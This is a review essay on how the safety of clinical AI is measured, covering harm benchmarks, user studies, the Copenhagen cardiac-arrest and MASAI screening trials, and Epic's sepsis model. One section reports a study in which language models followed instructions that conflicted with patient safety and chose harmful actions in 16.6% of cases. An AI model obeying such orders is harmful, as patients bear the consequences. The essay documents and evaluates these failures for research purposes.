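*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that can show what a model leaves out, which multiple-choice questions cannot. It is based on 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients, with details altered to protect the patients' identities. The benchmark lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a particular test. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counts as severe only if all three agreed. The model writes a plan in its own words, and LLM-based grading software matches the plan to the rated actions.

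In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. Of two sample answers, the stronger is to cancel the dose and refer her urgently to an allergist, and the weaker is to give it more slowly, with extra medication beforehand.

That weaker answer recommends something harmful, which was the less common kind of severe error. Across the 31 models in the first version of the study, 76.6% of severe errors were omissions, typically a test or follow-up the model failed to recommend. Omissions are hard for a busy doctor to spot because an incomplete plan looks much like a complete one.

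The first version also compared safety with ordinary benchmark scores. A model's safety score correlated with its result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (r = 0.61), and with its standing on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers (r = 0.64). Squaring these correlations shows that each benchmark accounts for around 40% of the variation in safety. Scores on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, did not correlate significantly with safety. This may be partly because nearly all current models do well on MedQA, so their scores vary little. As with the radiology questions, general ability and safety are related, but a buyer who knows one can still badly misjudge the other.

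The current version adds ten altered copies of each case, for 1,100 tasks in all. The systems gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that always recommends doing nothing, and its rate was 37%, worse than every model's. In the first version, ten internists answered a subset of the cases without AI. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points above them and the weakest models scored 19.2 points below. These comparisons help the defenders of AI more than its critics, because a 5% rate of potentially severe errors may seem less alarming when compared with the rate for the patient's own doctor.

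The overall score still depends on choices about how to weight harms, which no test can settle. It counts a moderate harm as eight times as bad as a mild one, and a severe harm as 24 times as bad as a mild one. The researchers chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable around them. That is a sensible reason if the aim is to rank models, but it does not show how much worse a severe harm is for a patient.

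The grading software agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. But it often counted an action as omitted if the plan only implied it, so the rates are probably too high for advice that a doctor will read with some judgement. Automated grading can also be much less reliable than this. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes a benchmark that uses a panel of LLMs to score harm, cites earlier work in which LLM judges hardly agreed at all on absolute scores (0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The difference is probably because the software of Wu and colleagues only has to recognise an action that doctors have already rated, not judge how harmful it is.

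Another difficulty is that developers can train on a published benchmark. Wu and colleagues released 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. They deliberately trained a small model on the released cases, and it scored almost perfectly on those but clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models they evaluated had such a gap.

### Following unsafe instructions

Researchers can use a direct measure of harm to test remedies as well as models. In a study led by Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system, researchers gave 20 downloadable models instructions that conflicted with patient safety and asked them to choose between harmful and safe actions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the models chose a harmful action 16.6% of the time. When the researchers added a reminder to verify or escalate a request that seemed unsafe,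 the rate fell to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. This is a useful improvement from a few extra sentences, although about one choice in ten was still harmful.

The study produced more than ten million outputs, but they came from 601 cases, 501 of which were variants of only 50 templates, so the outputs provide much less evidence than their number suggests. When researchers ran the same case ten times under the same conditions, the model's answers stayed in the same category in 80.4% of the sets. In the other sets, some models switched between safe and harmful choices, so a hospital that tries a prompt once and gets a safe answer has learned little about whether the next answer will be safe.

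Safety prompts helped less on MedGuard, a benchmark of 1,000 questions that researchers tested on 16 models. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes the gains from such prompts as limited and inconsistent. The two findings need not conflict, because a reminder to check can help a model that has received a bad order, but MedGuard tests a wide range of other behaviour. This includes whether a model protects confidential data, copes with a misspelled record, or gives the same prediction when only the patient's race changes. The average score on race was 0.11 out of 1, and telling a model to be careful is unlikely to fix this.

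The models also scored consistently higher on medical knowledge than on MedGuard's safety measures. This comparison is weak because the size of the gap depends on how hard each test's questions are. It is also unclear what a hospital should do with an overall safety score that mixes privacy, spelling and race, whereas a developer can act on the 0.11 because it identifies a specific failure.

### The strongest diagnostic scores

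Defenders of metrics can point to Microsoft's results on SDBench, a benchmark introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). SDBench turns 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters in which the doctor or AI system being tested decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates language models to make these decisions. The company published the full study in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

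Margins this large also matter for safety. On the hard cases, the physicians with references were wrong 64% of the time and MAI-DxO 17% of the time. For the system to do more harm overall on such cases, its errors would have to be nearly four times as harmful, on average, as the physicians'. That is possible, but it would be odd to assume it after the radiology results, in which errors were about as dangerous as chance would predict. However, the physicians worked alone, and a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases this difficult.

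The cases in SDBench raise more serious doubts. Journals publish cases that are instructive, and each of these ends in a firm diagnosis, so SDBench cannot measure how often a system would order an invasive test for someone with an ordinary headache. The clinicians who wrote the records had also already worked out what was worth including. A correct diagnosis is only one step in a patient's care, and SDBench does not test whether the treatment was right or came in time. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

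Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, think tidy test cases hide the failure that matters most in triage, where patients may not know which symptoms are important. A sudden, severe headache can mean bleeding around the brain, but a patient who is not asked may never mention that it began suddenly. They cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Given a complete history, models of this kind identified the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When researchers cut the information to a fifth, a cautious doctor would have asked more questions, but the models recognised that they could not yet decide in only 13.8% of consultations, up from 5.2% with a complete history, and they considered no wider a range of diagnoses.

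Selecting cases can also make a system look better than it is. In a study of autonomous primary care, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters where the AI's confidence passed a set threshold, and in 87.0% of the others. Such a filter is a reasonable safeguard if the product really hands the excluded patients to a clinician. The 96.3% then describes the AI together with the handover, so a hospital that skips the handover should not expect the same level of agreement.

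### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

Studies of medical imaging had already shown that a model can score well for the wrong reasons. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, combined X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. Models could identify the hospital almost perfectly, and one trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from them but only 0.82 at a third institution. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that detects collapsed lungs. Most of the positive images showed a chest drain, which is used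 to treat the condition. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without one, who still needed a diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, then found that COVID-19 detectors relied on features such as text markers on the X-ray. Developers can sometimes train a model not to use a shortcut, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that models corrected for demographic shortcuts at one hospital were often no longer fair at another.

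Moving a model to a new hospital is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it is used on. Testing at an outside hospital can expose a shortcut before any patient depends on the model. A hidden subgroup, such as patients with chest drains, is harder to find because someone must first think to look for it.

### Testing the steps as well as the answer

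In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) propose that benchmarks for systems that carry out whole clinical workflows should assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and resource use, as well as the final output. SDBench does part of this by recording which evidence a system requests and what the tests would cost. Sivanathan and colleagues want developers to add stress tests in which information is missing and a missed emergency is penalised far more heavily than a false alarm.

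A test that checks a system's steps as well as its answer might require it to ask how suddenly a headache began before ruling out a bleed. A system that guessed correctly without asking would pass an ordinary benchmark but rightly fail this test, because its guess may be wrong for the next patient. The test would in effect check a safety requirement. However, somebody has to decide which steps are compulsory. Good doctors take different routes to the same diagnosis, so a rigid list could penalise a system for a safe plan that the list leaves out.

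All these tests are cheap compared with a clinical trial. Wind and colleagues collected 40,800 answers without involving a patient, and a hospital could rerun such a test whenever a vendor changes the model. The tests are good at exposing particular kinds of failure, such as when a model omits follow-up or obeys a bad order, early enough for a developer to address them.

Wu and colleagues warn against reading such percentages as the frequency of real clinical events. Their own figure, potential for severe harm in 24.6% of cases, comes from difficult cases that they selected and assumes that a doctor follows the model's advice as if it were complete. In terms of the earlier formula, a harm benchmark measures how often the model errs and uses expert opinion in place of the actual severity of the result. It doesn't estimate how often a doctor or patient would notice the error in time, which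 can only be measured by studying people as they use the model.

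## Experiments with clinicians and patients using the AI

Copenhagen's emergency medical service has tested the same AI model twice, first on recorded calls and then on live calls in which staff saw its alerts. Few other models have been tested both ways, so the results are useful for checking whether a model's score predicts how well people perform with its help.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

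When someone's heart stops outside a hospital, the dispatcher who answers the emergency call has to recognise the cardiac arrest from a bystander's description and coach the bystander through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). *Race against time*, a Swedish doctoral thesis, estimates that the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without CPR and defibrillation. Dispatchers miss roughly a quarter of these arrests. The Danish company Corti built a model that listens to the call and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a probable cardiac arrest.

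In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran the model on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The model recognised 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed, and failed to recognise ten that they had identified. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. A Swedish team found a smaller advantage with its own model. According to ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* (2024), part of an international review of resuscitation research, the Swedish model recognised 36% of arrests within a minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers. By the end of the call, the figures were 86% and 84%.

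*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the Danish researchers' later trial of their model on live calls. From September 2018 to December 2019, they randomised 5,242 calls that the model had flagged as possible cardiac arrests. In about half, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, and the dispatcher could ignore it or send an ambulance and a physician at once. In the other half, the software recorded the alert without showing it.

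| | Model, 2014 recordings | Dispatchers, 2014 | Model, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The model did almost exactly as well on live calls as on recordings, so distribution shift does not explain why its alerts barely helped dispatchers. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests (296 of 318) when they saw the alerts and 90.5% (304 of 336) when the alerts were hidden, which is not a statistically significant difference. The alerts also made little difference to speed, as dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one. In 22 calls, a dispatcher missed a real arrest with a correct alert on the screen.

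Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) offer two possible explanations in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. (Two of the group work for Corti.) One is that the dispatchers lost confidence in the model because of frequent false alarms; more than four in five of the alerts shown were false. The other is a ceiling effect, meaning the dispatchers were already too good for the alerts to help much.

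The trial's numbers support the ceiling effect. Its designers planned for an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts were already recognising 90.5% of the arrests that the model flagged, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. With only 654 confirmed arrests, the result is compatible with anything from a fall in recognition of about two points to a rise of about seven. A rise of seven points would mean that the alerts helped dispatchers recognise most of the flagged arrests they would otherwise have missed. The trial therefore found no clear benefit but did not rule one out.

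Nobody has established which explanation is right, because the researchers recorded what dispatchers did but not why. They regret not training the dispatchers more, and suspect that seeing alerts on some calls may have taught dispatchers to do better on calls without alerts.

If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have raised the number of such dispatches by only 2.7%, which may well be justified for a condition that kills within minutes. A defender of metrics could therefore argue that the model was fine and the service failed to make good use of it. However, the trial did not test a service that sends an ambulance on every alert. Such a service would need its own test of what happens to other patients when crews are busy with false alarms.

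The model also helps least on some of the calls that dispatchers find hardest. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) examined the arrests it missed. The caller described a completely different condition in 31% of them and reported that the patient was breathing normally in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%. Misread breathing is also a common reason for dispatchers to miss an arrest, because gasping can sound like breathing over the phone.

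Newer tools have the same kind of evidence that Corti's model had in 2019. In 2026 UC San Diego announced that an AI coach had outperformed dispatchers at giving CPR instructions in a proof-of-concept comparison based on 12 real emergency calls.

### Chatbots and the people who consult them

Much more can go wrong when the user has no medical training and has to describe the problem in writing. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly develops a very severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama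 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that relied on whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them, who did about as well as the control group.

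In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, well below 94.9%, partly because users left out information. Researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message gave only some of the relevant information. Only seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. In about half of the conversations where the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer did not include one. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

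The chatbots themselves caused some of the failures. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions from MedQA, the set of licensing questions, that covered the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. They then repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their success on a given scenario did not predict how real people did on it.

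The study is limited because its participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms and its models date from 2024. Current models are far stronger and may be better at asking questions. But the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge would have helped very little with that task. The room for improvement was in getting the facts from users and communicating the answer to them.

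Doctors also gain less from using a chatbot than the chatbot's own score would lead one to expect. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 American doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it. In more recent work cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors seem to have benefited more when they had learned about AI first or when the tool was part of a collaborative process.

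A model's score shows how much help is available, and in these experiments users took up little of it.

### Whether doctors catch bad advice

Users can also err by trusting the model too much. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated ward at Imperial College London, with a mannequin as the patient, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care doctors saw six simulated patients with sepsis and set hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

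The doctor first chose doses unaided. A screen then showed recommended doses presented as an AI's, in the style of the AI Clinician, a research system for treating sepsis. The doctor chose again and said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves, without an AI, and made those for two of the six patients unsafe by setting doses far too high or too low. Nothing on the screen distinguished these from the safe ones. The doctors believed that the system had done well on past data but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

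The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract also includes cases where the doctor did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior doctor would probably have stopped it. Without that assumption, about one in six unsafe recommendations would have reached the patient.

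Junior doctors, defined as those with less than five years in intensive care, stopped unsafe advice themselves almost as often as senior doctors (79% versus 83%), but wanted a second opinion far more often (in 70% of cases versus 28%). Counting those requests, the juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations, slightly more than the seniors. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch unsafe advice therefore needs someone for the junior doctors to ask, including at night.

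Explanations did not seem to help. The screen offered four kinds, including a ranking of the factors behind the recommendation and the predicted effect on mortality. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they paid no more attention to the explanations and did not look back at the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. The sample is small, but the result counts against any safety argument that relies on explanations to help staff catch errors.

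In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a recommendation they had just rejected.

In the earlier formula, the factor *u* is the probability that nobody catches an error in time. In the simulation, it was 17% for this task, or 8% if we assume that every request for help works. In practice, doctors would probably catch fewer errors of this kind, because the simulation had no time pressure, the unsafe doses were extreme, and a third of all the advice was bad, which tends to keep people alert. If an AI gives dangerous advice once a month, the doctor on duty that day may have stopped looking for it. But a real ward also has nurses and pharmacists who might object to a strange dose.

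Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, appears to be much stronger when the error is less glaring. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A wrong mammogram rating can look more plausible than a huge overdose. The intensive care doctors had also committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them.

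Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with doctors who were free to ignore the chatbot. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. One group could consult error-free suggestions from ChatGPT, while the other group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the chatbot, and the group with the flawed suggestions had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. Because both groups had a chatbot, the trial shows how bad advice affects doctors compared with good advice, but not whether a hospital's doctors would do better without a chatbot.

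Experiments that plant errors may also exaggerate how readily doctors copy an AI in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before the consultation. A classifier was barely better than chance at distinguishing their clinical notes from those of doctors who had not received the assessment. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

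### Trials that measure what happens to patients

Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the Oxford chatbot study, argues that standardised tests alone cannot show whether these systems are safe for the public (reported in the eye-care magazine mivision, 2026). He compares them to new medicines, which need clinical trials before approval.

The strongest alternative to a safety case is a randomised trial that measures patient outcomes. The experiments above measured whether people recognised, diagnosed or prescribed correctly, but not whether patients were harmed. A trial's result reflects all four factors of the earlier formula together, so researchers do not have to estimate them separately or guess how they affect one another. Festor and colleagues mention an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but made outcomes worse in use, which only a study of outcomes could have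 revealed.

The Copenhagen trial revealed a hazard it was not designed to study. The servers were too small for the workload, and the model processed only 74.7% of the calls received during the trial. Its 85.0% sensitivity applies only to those calls. If the downtime was random, as the researchers believe, the model recognised about 63% of all arrests, fewer than the dispatchers did. Testing the model on recordings could not have revealed this problem because the fault was in the servers.

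The best example of a large trial is MASAI, which tested AI in Swedish breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women randomised between April 2021 and December 2022.

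The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Readers missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly after a clear scan. Both kinds are close to the harm that screening is meant to prevent. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group had 1.76. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than the smallest stage (38 against 48), and the radiologists had less reading to do.

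MASAI was a non-inferiority trial designed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The best estimate was a 12% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore narrowly met its aim, but it did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. An 18% increase, the worst case in that interval, would mean about one additional interval cancer for every 3,000 women, which a health service might accept in return for the saved work.

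The trial also allows a rare comparison between a metric and an outcome. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, so the share of cancers missed by screening fell by about a quarter, but the rate of interval cancers fell by only 12%. The figures differ because sensitivity also depends on how many cancers screening finds. Based on the published rates, radiologists found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The sensitivity figure is correct, but using it to measure harm avoided would make the benefit look about twice as large.

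MASAI should also reassure people worried by the experiment with the 27 radiologists. Wrong suggestions did serious damage in that experiment, but 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong by design. In MASAI, radiologists did their normal job using a real product with its actual error rate, and the results were at least about as good as those of two human readers. An experiment with planted errors shows how much damage a mistake can do once it happens, while a trial's results also depend on how often mistakes happen.

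### What a trial leaves open

Even a trial of this size provides little evidence about very rare harms. Among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group, a failure that affects one woman in 50,000 would have had about a one-in-three chance of not occurring at all, and a single case would have barely changed the average results. Finding such failures requires either far more patients, as the rule of three shows, or someone who thinks about how the system could fail and tests for it directly. Failures limited to small groups of patients are hard to find for the same reason. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, which is valuable, but the trial could only show this for groups that the researchers had thought to examine.

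Applying a trial's result in another place is harder. MASAI compared AI with two radiologists per mammogram. In countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the software would replace a different procedure, and the radiologists would have different training and habits. In the Copenhagen trial, the dispatchers were nurses and paramedics who already recognised nine in ten of the flagged arrests. A service with less skilled call handlers might get much more from the alerts, but the trial did not test this.

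A further problem is that software changes faster than trials can be run and published. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and by the time the study came out in February 2026, developers had replaced the models in it with better ones. A drug stays the same molecule throughout its trial, but a hospital that buys screening software because of MASAI may receive a later version, and someone has to decide whether the result still applies.

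Repeating the trial for each version would be safest, but no vendor could do so as fast as new models now appear. A cheaper option is to run the new version on the mammograms stored from the trial and compare its errors with the old version's. If the new version makes fewer errors of every kind, the buyer has good reason to rely on the trial's result. If it makes fewer errors overall but some new ones, the buyer needs a reason to think that radiologists will catch the new errors as often as they caught the old ones, and a test on stored images cannot provide one.

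Sujan and colleagues planned to build a safety case for Corti's system at the Welsh Ambulance Service. The system would have to understand Welsh as well as English, and there may be too few cardiac arrest calls in Welsh to train it. The Copenhagen results don't cover Welsh calls, so the developers would have to argue, with evidence, that the system can handle them. They planned to start with a hazard analysis, turn the risks into safety requirements for the service and then for the model and its screen, and test the system in a simulated call centre. Those tests would measure how quickly operators recognise an arrest and act on it, without putting patients at risk. But they could only partly show whether operators on a busy shift would heed a correct alert, which operators failed to do in 22 of the Danish calls.

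## What happened when clinical AI was put into use

The best-known failure of clinical AI in ordinary use is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it before anyone outside the company had published a test of it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight of them to find one case.

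Doctors were already treating most of the septic patients the model flagged. It flagged 843, and 660 of them got antibiotics in time anyway. The alert could have made a difference to the other 183, about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged. In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning the model requires, and pointed to the same 183 patients as people the model would have caught. Epic had a point about the 183, which is a lot of patients for one health system in less than 11 months, but staff would have had to respond to alerts on nearly 7,000 patients to reach them.

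In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why the two AUCs differed. Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis and its timing differently, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team thought its own definition was the one that mattered to patients.

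*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults at the same health system, which measured how much the timing of the model's scores mattered. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect a serious infection, so the model's predictions were probably based partly on signs of that suspicion in the record.

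Two of the premises needed to infer safety from a score failed here, because the labels were unreliable and the test credited predictions that came too late to be useful. A third was doubtful. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports, from a study of nine hospitals, that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

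### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company as saying it began work in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared. The new version replaces the old labels with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and each hospital can retrain the model on its own patients.

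These changes improved the model's performance. In their 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. The new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, so its performance didn't depend only on picking up clinicians' existing suspicions.

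The model's measured performance still depends on which patients are included and how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. These patients seldom have sepsis and are easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the ones a ward nurse will be watching, the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It also fell to 0.75 when the researchers dropped every score that came after the first order for a lactate test, another sign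 that a doctor is worried. Dropping scores that came after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference.

Hospitals can't copy one another's alert thresholds either. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37.

In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of the model, while 95 were using the new one. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic answered that most of those studies tested first-generation models, which is true, but the findings remain relevant to hospitals that still use them.

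Sepsis alerts with a mediocre AUC may still be useful. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies with 19,580 patients, in which alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) contrasts Epic's first model with TREWS, a Johns Hopkins system that nurses and intensive care doctors helped design and that was associated with fewer sepsis deaths at several hospitals. Mirugwe attributes much of TREWS's better results to the clinicians' involvement but acknowledges that the two systems also differ in training data, prediction target and institutional support. Hospitals that introduce an alert often improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time, so these associations may overstate the alert's own effect.

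### Retinal photographs and health care costs

Two older cases went wrong for different reasons. The first concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if untreated. In tests on stored photographs, Google's model detected the disease about as well as specialists did. Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it in clinics in Thailand, where working conditions produced many photographs too unclear for the model to grade. Patients with ungraded photographs needed a referral to a specialist, which burdened both the patients and the service. Slow internet connections also delayed results. None of these problems involved a wrong diagnosis. They arose because the clinics did not have the workflow Google had tested, in which clear photographs arrive instantly.

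More recent evidence from India shows that accuracy itself fell in clinical use. Mirugwe describes a retinopathy algorithm with a sensitivity of 87% in validation. In public clinics in northern India, its sensitivity was between 60% and 80%, and its specificity was as low as 14%, so most people without the disease could get a false alarm. Part of the cause was the clinics' cameras, which work without eye drops to widen the pupil. They took poorer photographs than those in the validation set, so the test images did not represent the ones from the clinics.

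The second case is an American algorithm that helped health systems choose patients for extra care. It scored patients by their expected health care costs, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that it systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

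The cost algorithm is the more troubling of the two because it could have passed almost any ordinary test. If its predictions are checked against actual costs, a model that predicts costs perfectly gets a perfect score, and the patients it harms aren't counted as errors. Splitting the results by race might not reveal the problem either, because the predicted costs could be accurate for both groups. To find the problem, someone had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict and then compare the scores with a separate measure of illness.

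*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses all three systems as examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody is clearly responsible for validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system. The term fits the sepsis model especially well because the vendor left local testing to hospitals, and many hospitals relied on the vendor.

### Recalls and incident reports

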